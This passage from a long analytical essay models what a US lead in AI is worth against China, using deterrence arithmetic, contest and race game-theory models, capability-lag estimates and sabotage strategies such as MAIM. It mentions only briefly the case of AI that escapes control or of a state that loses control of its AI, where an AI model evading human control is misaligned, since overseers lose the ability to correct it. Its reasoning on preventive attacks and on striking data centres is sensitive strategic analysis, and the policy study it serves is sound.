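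The same experiments also show how much the technology mattered. When he corrected only one of the Iraqi mistakes, the Iraqis still lost disastrously, because American sensors and guns could exploit whatever mistake was left. The mistakes gave American forces targets to hit, and advanced American equipment made those mistakes far more damaging than they were when he simulated less advanced equipment. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the battle was unusually well documented, and no real war could offer the same comparison.

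A contest model suits this case better than a growth model, but its usual treatment of weapon quality needs to change. The simplest contest models multiply a side's effort by a fixed number for better weapons. If Biddle is right, that number depends on the opponent. An M1 tank might be worth ten enemy tanks against an army that leaves itself exposed, and perhaps two against a skilled one. A government that measured its lead against an exposed army would then overestimate its lead against a skilled one.

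Growth still matters indirectly. Beckley would say that the United States had better tanks and better crews because it was rich, and one war between a rich country and a much poorer one can't separate the effects of wealth from those of skill. The war also can't show how the same weapons would have done against an equally skilled army, or without the five months the coalition had to bring its forces to the desert unopposed. The coalition's aim was limited to getting Iraq out of Kuwait, which it did within six weeks, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

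## How a weaker side can limit a stronger one

In 1991 Iraq could not inflict enough harm on the coalition to outweigh the value of freeing Kuwait. A country with a secure second strike could inflict that much harm, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do terrible damage in return. It doesn't have to match the stronger side's forces, and most improvements in those forces do little to reduce its ability to retaliate.

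Suppose the follower has 200 nuclear weapons, and the leader has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Leader's chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If the weaker side has about 200 weapons, raising the share the leader can destroy from 50 to 95 percent might be very expensive, and about ten weapons would still survive. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut the expected number of survivors from about two to 0.2. But if victory is worth 100 to the leader and each surviving weapon would do 1,000 of damage, an attack is worthwhile only if the leader can destroy more than 99.95 percent of the weapons, even if it is otherwise certain to win.

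In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to economic leads. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have needed a great power as an ally. Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AI would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, at least for taking territory.

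He compares older wars to wrestling matches and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the leader values a disputed island at 50 and the follower at 100. If standing firm wins the island unless war breaks out, then whatever the size of their armies, the leader should accept a risk of up to 50/1,050, or 4.8 percent, and the follower up to 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent.

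But if the leader could halve its own losses in a nuclear war, its limit would also rise to 9.1 percent. An imperfect first-strike capability or missile defence might therefore improve the leader's bargaining position, even if it would never choose to start a nuclear war. Fearon expects the follower to respond with countermeasures, which may themselves be costly and dangerous.

Conventional superiority is still useful against countries without nuclear weapons, and sometimes in conflicts over territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

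### What a decisive military advantage requires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions under which the first country to build artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. First, the country's military capability would have to jump, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. Second, ASI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to make credible threats of retaliation. In the paper's example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. Much better American tanks or aircraft would not change that decision unless they also made the city safer.

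Katzke and Futerman take these conditions from people who want the United States to race for ASI, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They argue that the conditions make a race extremely dangerous, not that ASI would meet them. If American AI could block Chinese or Russian retaliation, those countries would have good reason to attack before the Americans finished it.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

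A weaker side's submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because the stronger side can't find them all at once. Advanced AI might change that by combining data from many sensors to track them. It might also guide interceptors against the few missiles that escaped an attack, or break into the systems that carry orders to launch.

Fearon doubts all three. To destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and no realistic test is possible, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. He also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that decoys can make it arbitrarily hard to combine sensor data. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile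 submarines into large lakes, where enemy antisubmarine forces can't reach them.

He considers perfect missile defence harder still. Missiles can change course unpredictably and fly among decoys, and nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. A country can defend against cyber attack by disconnecting its critical systems from outside networks (air-gapping). Damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

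The table above is nevertheless least reassuring about cyber attack, because it is based on the assumption that each weapon survives or fails independently. One flaw in a shared command system could disable all 200 at once. Building another 200 weapons would not help if they used the same system, but a separate way of sending orders might.

Fearon's argument also depends on the follower noticing a threat and responding in time. If the follower needs ten years to build quieter submarines and the leader needs two to learn to track the old ones, the follower's deterrent could be weak for eight years. The leader also faces delays, because it needs sensors and weapons as well as software. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

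A government can't test such an attack beforehand, which seems a very good reason not to launch one in peacetime. This is less reassuring in a crisis, because a government that expects the other side to strike may prefer bad odds to waiting. Fearon, too, considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely danger than a planned attack.

### When growth favours attack and then defence

Large conventional forces can also protect a weaker side. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In its models, rising investment first helps the attacker and later the defender, even if the ratio between the two sides' investments stays the same.

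In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at a limited number of points along a front. The defender doesn't know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for ten attacking brigades, and each defending brigade destroys two attacking ones.

| Brigades on each side | Defending brigades at each point | Points attacked | Brigades that break through |
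|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A small defending army leaves parts of the front thinly held, which an attacker can exploit, but a larger one fills the front. Once the defender has 50 brigades, an attacking army of any size will fail to break through, because only ten attacking brigades fit at any one point and five defending brigades can destroy them. A leader with three times the follower's output could field 150 brigades and still fail to break through.

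Garfinkel and Dafoe give the German invasion of France in 1940 as an example. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, and the Germans took advantage of this gap. If both sides had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

The model of software works similarly. Attacker and defender both search for flaws in the defender's programs, and the attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D at random, the expected number of usable flaws is

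A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. The attacker has 9 usable ones if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. If both sides find all 100, the attacker has none. AI that searches for flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and they have to install the repairs. If 9 flaws are left, an attacker that needs only one still has plenty to choose from, as in the earlier contests where one breach was enough. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers' and defenders' automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

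Both models vary the quantity of effort but hold its quality constant. If the invader's new technology means that a defending brigade destroys only one attacking brigade instead of two, the defender needs 100 brigades to close the front. With 50 on each side, 25 would now break through, so a technological lead can reopen a front that the defender previously had enough brigades to close.

The pattern probably fails for missile defence. If interceptors stop 80 percent of missiles, two get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. More interceptors per missile would help, but stopping every missile would take something like a solid wall of them, and they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a warship under attack, but the same arithmetic applies to a city facing nuclear retaliation. In that case the follower fires the missiles, so growth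 on both sides strengthens its deterrent. It is less clear whether the pattern fails for drone swarms, because defensive drones can hover around a target and attack several enemies in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around it.

### The limits of intelligence and speed

Being unpredictable can help a weaker side against an opponent with far better AI. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that armies have learned to do this, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. For example, a defender might be able to guard only one of two mountain passes and choose between them by tossing a coin in private. If an attack succeeds 20 percent of the time at a guarded pass and 90 percent at an unguarded one, the attacker wins 55 percent of the time however clever it is, unless it can see where the defenders go.

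This limits the value of cleverness more than that of strength. If better weapons raised the two figures to 60 and 100 percent, the attacker would win 80 percent of the time despite the coin. Weisiger again uses the example of the German attack in 1940. It fooled the French and British, but they could have encircled the attacking army if they had reacted sooner. He argues that even the best option an AI might find would still be a gamble. A new military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

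Speed also has limits, because opponents respond to whatever hurts them most. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so an army that relied on AI would constantly have to replace its equipment. If the technological leader loses 10 percent of its drones every day and builds 500 a day, it can keep only 5,000 in service. A rival that builds 1,000 a day and loses the same share can keep 10,000, so the leader's drones have to be twice as useful to make up for the difference.

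Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and outdated ones, but to help much less against another advanced army. Even a complete victory on the battlefield may not bring the political result the winner wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. These are sound objections to the idea that the smarter side always wins, but they are less convincing if the leader also has the larger factories, because it can then replace its losses more easily.

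### Why a follower may fight early

An economic follower can often wait without serious loss. In the three-year example at the start, the leader gained 30 before the follower caught up. If inventing the technology had cost the leader 40 and copying it had cost the follower 5, the follower would have ended up 5 better off than the leader. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and count on using the technology better.

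A military follower may be worse off if it waits. Suppose it has a 45 percent chance of winning a war today but expects only a 30 percent chance in five years, when the leader's new weapons will be in service. The prize is worth 100, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Fighting now is worth 45 − 10 = 35 to the follower. If it waits and the two sides later divide the prize according to their odds of winning, it gets 30. The follower does better by fighting now, even though it would probably lose.

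Both sides could do better than this with a lasting settlement. If the leader gave the follower 40, it would keep 60, whereas a war now is worth only 55 − 10 = 45 to it. But in five years the follower could expect just 30 − 10 = 20 from a war, so the leader could cut the follower's share to little more than 20 and the follower would have no better option. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this as a commitment problem. The leader can't bind itself today to be generous once it is stronger, so the follower has no reason to believe a promise to keep giving it 40.

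In this example, the follower prefers war if the expected fall in its odds is worth more than the losses from fighting. The fall is worth 15, so a war with losses of 20 would not be worthwhile, and the expected losses from a war that risked nuclear retaliation would be far too high. Uncertainty also favours waiting. If the follower thinks there is only an even chance that its odds will fall, it can expect 37.5 from waiting, more than the 35 from war. It prefers to fight only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its odds will fall.

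A country about to lose its lead can reason the same way, as American hawks did in the late 1940s. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider war over AGI unlikely, but think a country is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This is plausible because a country that already has AGI knows what it would lose, while a country trying to stop a rival has to guess.

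In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply the commitment problem to AI. They consider preventive war particularly plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

### Sabotage instead of war

A follower may be able to slow the leader without starting a war. In the same example, suppose sabotage takes 2 off the follower's payoff and has a 50 percent chance of keeping its odds at 45 percent. Sabotage is then worth 37.5 − 2 = 35.5 to the follower, slightly more than a war, as long as it doesn't cause one.

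Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their theory, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, and the threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the attacks could range from hacking data centres to bombing them or their power supplies.

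*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know the other's progress well enough to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, whereas in nuclear deterrence the trigger is an attack that everyone can see.

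These objections are strongest against open bombing. Mueller points out that a small covert attack may be hard to trace and therefore hard to deter. It may also take so little from the attacker that even a tiny chance of success justifies it. In the example, an attempt that sets the follower back 0.1 points is worth making if it has a 1 percent chance of saving the follower those 15 points. However, attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage to stop a large AI programme.

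Espionage could make sabotage less attractive. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can keep up with the leader if they can steal its work, but have more reason to attack if it prevents the theft. They mention a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. The real danger may be smaller, because players risk nothing by attacking in a game.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in a game played once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, although repetition usually makes cooperation easier. "Wonder weapons" and the option of striking first also make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes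 possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others.

Governments could make an attack less tempting by making it less likely to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Measures to prevent an attack can conflict. Mueller notes that a country can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

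CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. The paper still recommends that American officials use a simulated scenario to work out when and how they might try to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

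Data centres have already come under attack for other reasons. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, describes the attacks as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, and as the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centres. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable to drones, but damaging three of them falls far short of stopping a great power's AI research.

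### Finding allies

A follower can also improve its odds by forming an alliance. In a ratio contest with m = 3, a leader with 120 units of resources beats a follower with 100 units 63 percent of the time. If a third country with 40 units joins the follower, the leader wins only 39 percent of the time. The third country has a strong reason to join if it expects to be the next target, because it would beat the leader alone only about 4 percent of the time.

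If the coalition loses a fifth of its strength because partners leave the work to each other, the leader again wins 55 percent of the time. Alliances also can't offset every lead, since a leader that doubled its resources to 240 would beat even a perfectly united coalition 83 percent of the time. Katzke and Futerman therefore require a decisive advantage to hold against "all plausible coalitions" of armed forces and AI systems.

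The leader's behavior affects whether a coalition forms. Mueller suggests that American reassurances and rewards may work better with third countries than with China. If the leader shares its technology with the third country in the example, that country may stay neutral and leave the follower at 37 percent.

A follower without nuclear weapons benefits most from an ally that has them. But the ally has to bid in Fearon's auction on the follower's behalf, and it may care less about the outcome. If the ally values the disputed island at 20, it should accept a risk of nuclear war of only 2 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the leader. The follower would have accepted 9.1 percent if it had its own nuclear weapons.

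## What a lead in AI would be worth in each kind of model

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to nine months behind the best American ones. A lead of that size is worth very little in some growth and contest models and nearly everything in others, depending mostly on what doubles during those months and how fast.

### How far behind Chinese models are

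To measure a lag, researchers ask when a leading model first performed as well as the follower's newest one does. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested. CAISI treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task from

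chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − capability))

CAISI's published scale uses the difference-form contest function, with a task in place of the rival. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any task. If DeepSeek had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

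DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results and included some that aren't public. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's data show the gap widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

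Laboratories release models every few months, so the measured lag also depends on which of the leader's models is used for comparison. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 110 in July, and the follower releases one that scores 105 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the last leading model the follower has beaten, and one month if measured from the first that still beats it. A straight line between the leader's two scores passes 105 in April, which gives a lag of four months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the line.

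The same problem may explain an apparent inconsistency in Epoch AI's figures. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. But it also estimates that the leading models gain 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

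The American lead over China looks smallest when it is given as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the lead at 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. But two models can score almost the same on a test because it has become easy for both. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 on a set of school mathematics problems, against 99.5 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

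Observers disagreed about whether China had caught up with America after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat both leading American models in one kind of coding test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind and more likely six in *On Kimi K3*. He added that "the months are denser now", so the same lag covers more progress than it used to. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

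By late November, however, estimates of China's lag were growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the lag, now three to six months, will grow to as many as nine if American companies manage to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's answers. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of that gap.

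Over the longer period since 2023, the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI's data. Six months is therefore a reasonable round figure. But outsiders can measure only the models they can use. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and some Chinese laboratories have also started keeping their best models to themselves. The lag between the best models that the two governments could use in a war might therefore be longer or shorter than the published one.

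### The gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in computing power, but estimates of its lead differ by a factor of two. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, puts it at roughly 10. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that gives about 11 if the United States tightens its export controls. It also cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia.

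The 4 percent covers one company's new chips in one year, so it leaves out the chips China already has, smuggles in or rents abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, for instance, reportedly trained their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on such rentals, which may be why the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed its next releases.

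A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one laboratory can use. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's AI computing power in a single project, while the largest American company has 15 to 20 percent. A fivefold national advantage then shrinks to an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times between the leading projects.

If effective computing power (the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software) doubles every six months, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about 20 months. The measured lag is about a third of that. Heim explains part of the difference by comparing chips to production lines. A firm with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many. Even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models. Copying probably explains much of the rest.

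China's other strengths are unlikely to close the gap soon. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### What six months are worth

The lag formula converts these figures into a lead ratio, and the ratio contest function with m = 1 converts that ratio into odds. The table shows the results for effective computing power, which doubles every six months, and for factories in a fast-growing economy, which double every two years. The last row uses the longest lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could have by 2028.

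| Lag | Ratio of effective computing power | Leader's chance | Ratio of factories | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 61% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 6 months | 2 | 67% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 74% | 1.30 | 56% |
| 24 months | 16 | 94% | 2 | 67% |

A more decisive contest widens the difference between the columns. At m = 3, a six-month lag gives the leader an 89 percent chance of winning if computing power decides the contest and 63 percent if factories do. Under the all-pay rule, the leader wins for certain in every row.

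Neither ratio measures military strength, though. Effective computing power is an input to research, and doubling it doesn't double military strength. CAISI's figures give some idea of what a lag changes. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, a model with 14 times the odds of success succeeds 93 percent of the time. But if the weaker model already succeeds 99 percent of the time, the stronger one only reaches 99.9 percent, and if the weaker one succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the stronger one still fails almost every time. A six-month lead would therefore matter most in a war that depended on tasks of middling difficulty.

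The factory column is based on the assumption that Chinese industry lags American industry by the same six months as Chinese AI, and there is no reason to expect that. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, according to Stanford's index, so the ratio may well be below 1 in some kinds of factory.

A third ratio, that of computing power, may matter more than either. Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees. A country with ten times the computing power can employ about ten times as many of them, even if each is no better than its Chinese counterpart. If the military value of AI depends on the amount of work it does, the relevant ratio is 10 and the leader's chance of winning at m = 1 is 91 percent. If it depends on having the best model, the ratio is closer to the one in the first column. Quantity and quality also depend on different policies, since a follower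 that steals the leader's model gets its quality but none of the leader's chips.

### The case that a short lead could be decisive

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even fairly gradual progress could let one project dominate, if progress speeds up more than spying and copying do. Suppose a follower takes a year to copy an advance, and AI then makes research 20 times faster but copying only four times faster. The lag shrinks to three months, but in those three months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. The military value of a short lead, like its economic value, therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as research.

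Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to war in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be like the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years. He says the coalition lost 31 tanks in that war and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead is worth only five years of ordinary progress. For six months to be worth 25 years, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as usual. The AI Futures Project has modelled a case in which AI makes the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger and every AI researcher is as good as the best humans. AI progress speeds up only 25 times in that case, because the researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. At that speed,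 six months are worth about 12 years, and weapons research also needs factories and physical tests. The comparison with Iraq also has a weakness, because Biddle's simulation suggests that American losses would have been much higher against a skilled army with the same outdated equipment.

Aschenbrenner's second argument doesn't need decades of progress. If AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate systems roughly as capable as people from much more capable ones. The first superhuman systems might then disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. He also thinks a lead of a couple of years could let a country use drones and better sensors to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, which Fearon doubts.

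In its scenario, the AI Futures Project expects China to trail the United States by three to six months through 2028, and it thinks this short lag could decide who controls the future. The argument depends heavily on when AI starts to automate its own development. In its essay on China, the group expects Chinese firms to make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if export controls stay weak, and by the late 2030s if they become strict. If the automation starts before then, the United States has the advantage, but the group agrees that China would be in a strong position if it starts later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November 2026 forecast, reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By the group's reasoning, such an early date makes the present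 lag matter more.

Anthropic took a similar position in May 2026. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and thought that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI will increasingly do this research itself. It also expects a government to field new AI abilities, such as better targeting, "in weeks, not years". The Pentagon took almost nine months to add ChatGPT to its office platform, so that timeline looks optimistic for anything that has to go through normal procurement. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict, which is a reason to treat its recommendations with some caution, but not to think its figures are wrong.

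Despite this, Anthropic doesn't claim that the first country to reach a given level wins. It rejects the word "race" because the competition has no finish line, and warns that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster. In September 2026 its chief executive called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that progress in capabilities should leave time for work on preventing the risks. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. With a six-month lead, they could delay for six months before the two sides were level. The lead is then useful even if nobody ever fights, because it gives a country time to be cautious. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer.

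### Fast copying and limited returns

The best evidence for fast copying comes from people who think the lead is important. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and so get nearly the same capability at a fraction of the cost. The AI Futures Project says that the big AI companies are all within about a year of each other because they constantly learn one another's methods by reading papers, studying rivals' models and hiring rivals' staff.

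But copying also depends on what the leader allows. The lag apparently shortened in the first half of 2026, when Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, and may now be growing again. If models become more valuable, both governments will probably guard them more closely. Strict secrecy would also slow the leader, because researchers might refuse to work on a closed military base, so the lead ratio could shrink even if the lag grew. For example, a six-month lag gives a ratio of 2 if computing power doubles every six months, but a nine-month lag gives a ratio of only 1.7 if it doubles every 12 months.

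Even a lead that lasts may not be worth much in a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in the best model becomes military domination, and why so many arguments ignore manufacturing, logistics and alliances. These seem the right questions to ask about a six-month lead in today's models. They are weaker objections to Aschenbrenner's argument, because he also expects robots and automated factories to produce the interceptors and drones.

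### How race models use the answer

Game theorists who model the AI race usually assume a number for the value of winning, rather than try to work it out, and then ask whether two states would race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the winner's advantage, W. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximise safety, and one of them eventually reaches superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser does as well as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both sides lose C.

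The chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference form. If the two states are equally capable and luck plays a fairly small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper), each has an even chance when both make the same choice. One that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Given a rival that pauses, the expected payoffs are

pausing: 0.5 + 0.5(1 − W)

racing: 0.82(0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.18(1 − W)

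Suppose that losing control would cost as much as a safe win would gain, so C = 1. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.57, so each state races. If W is 0.7, pausing is worth 0.65 and racing 0.63, and a mutual pause can last. The general condition for a lasting pause is

C ≥ 2.59W − 1

When W is below about 0.39, the right side is negative, so neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause, no matter how little it fears losing control. The gain from racing is too small to justify a 15 percent chance of ruining the prize.

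The contest models can give a rough value for W. If the two sides divide a prize in proportion to their strength, 1 − W is the weaker side's share divided by the stronger side's. The table uses the lead ratios from above.

| Lead | Shares of the prize | W | A mutual pause can last if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, factories | 54% and 46% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Six months, computing power | 67% and 33% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
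| Two years, computing power | 94% and 6% | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| Any lead, all-pay rule | 100% and 0% | 1 | 1.6 |

The first row applies to a government that sees AI as a way to get richer a little sooner, and the last row to one that expects a decisive military contest. The two governments could agree on how long the lag is and how dangerous the technology is, and still disagree about whether to race.

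Even when a mutual pause can last, the states may not reach it. If one state is already racing, the other does better by pausing only if C is at least 9.9W − 1, which is 8.9 when the winner takes everything. In that case, if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

An existing lead makes the follower harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both paused, and W is 1. The leader would keep to a mutual pause if C is at least 0.4, but the follower would do so only if C is at least 2.8, because racing would raise the follower's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. In this model, a large lead gives the United States more freedom to pause but gives China less reason to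 join, unless the United States also makes losing less harmful to China.

RAND's game gives the first mover and the second mover separate payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that develops at the normal pace against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Each country accelerates, whatever the other does, if

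(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.2, A is 100 and c is 10. If the second country gets only 40, the left side is 18 and both accelerate. Each can then expect 60, although each would get 70 if both kept to the normal pace, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second country can instead copy the technology quickly and get 80, the left side falls to 6. Both countries can then stay at the normal pace and expect 90 each, and neither gains by accelerating alone. They might still race if each expects the other to.

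Fast copying therefore raises B, which makes a race less attractive in this game. For a government that cares about its position relative to its rival, B would in effect be lower again, because the government would count the leader's gain as its own loss.

Restraint is harder when AGI is likely to arrive soon. In a longer version of the game, Abraham and colleagues let the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With B at 40, both countries can keep to a normal pace if doing so earns each of them enough extra per round to outweigh the temptation to accelerate. That extra return has to be about 0.9 if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10 percent, and 8 if the chance is 50 percent. Both figures assume that each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives.

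### Cyber operations as a test

Hacking is the closest thing today to a test of whether having the best AI model is enough. It requires no factories, and an attacker can copy tools at almost no cost and may need only one way into a network.

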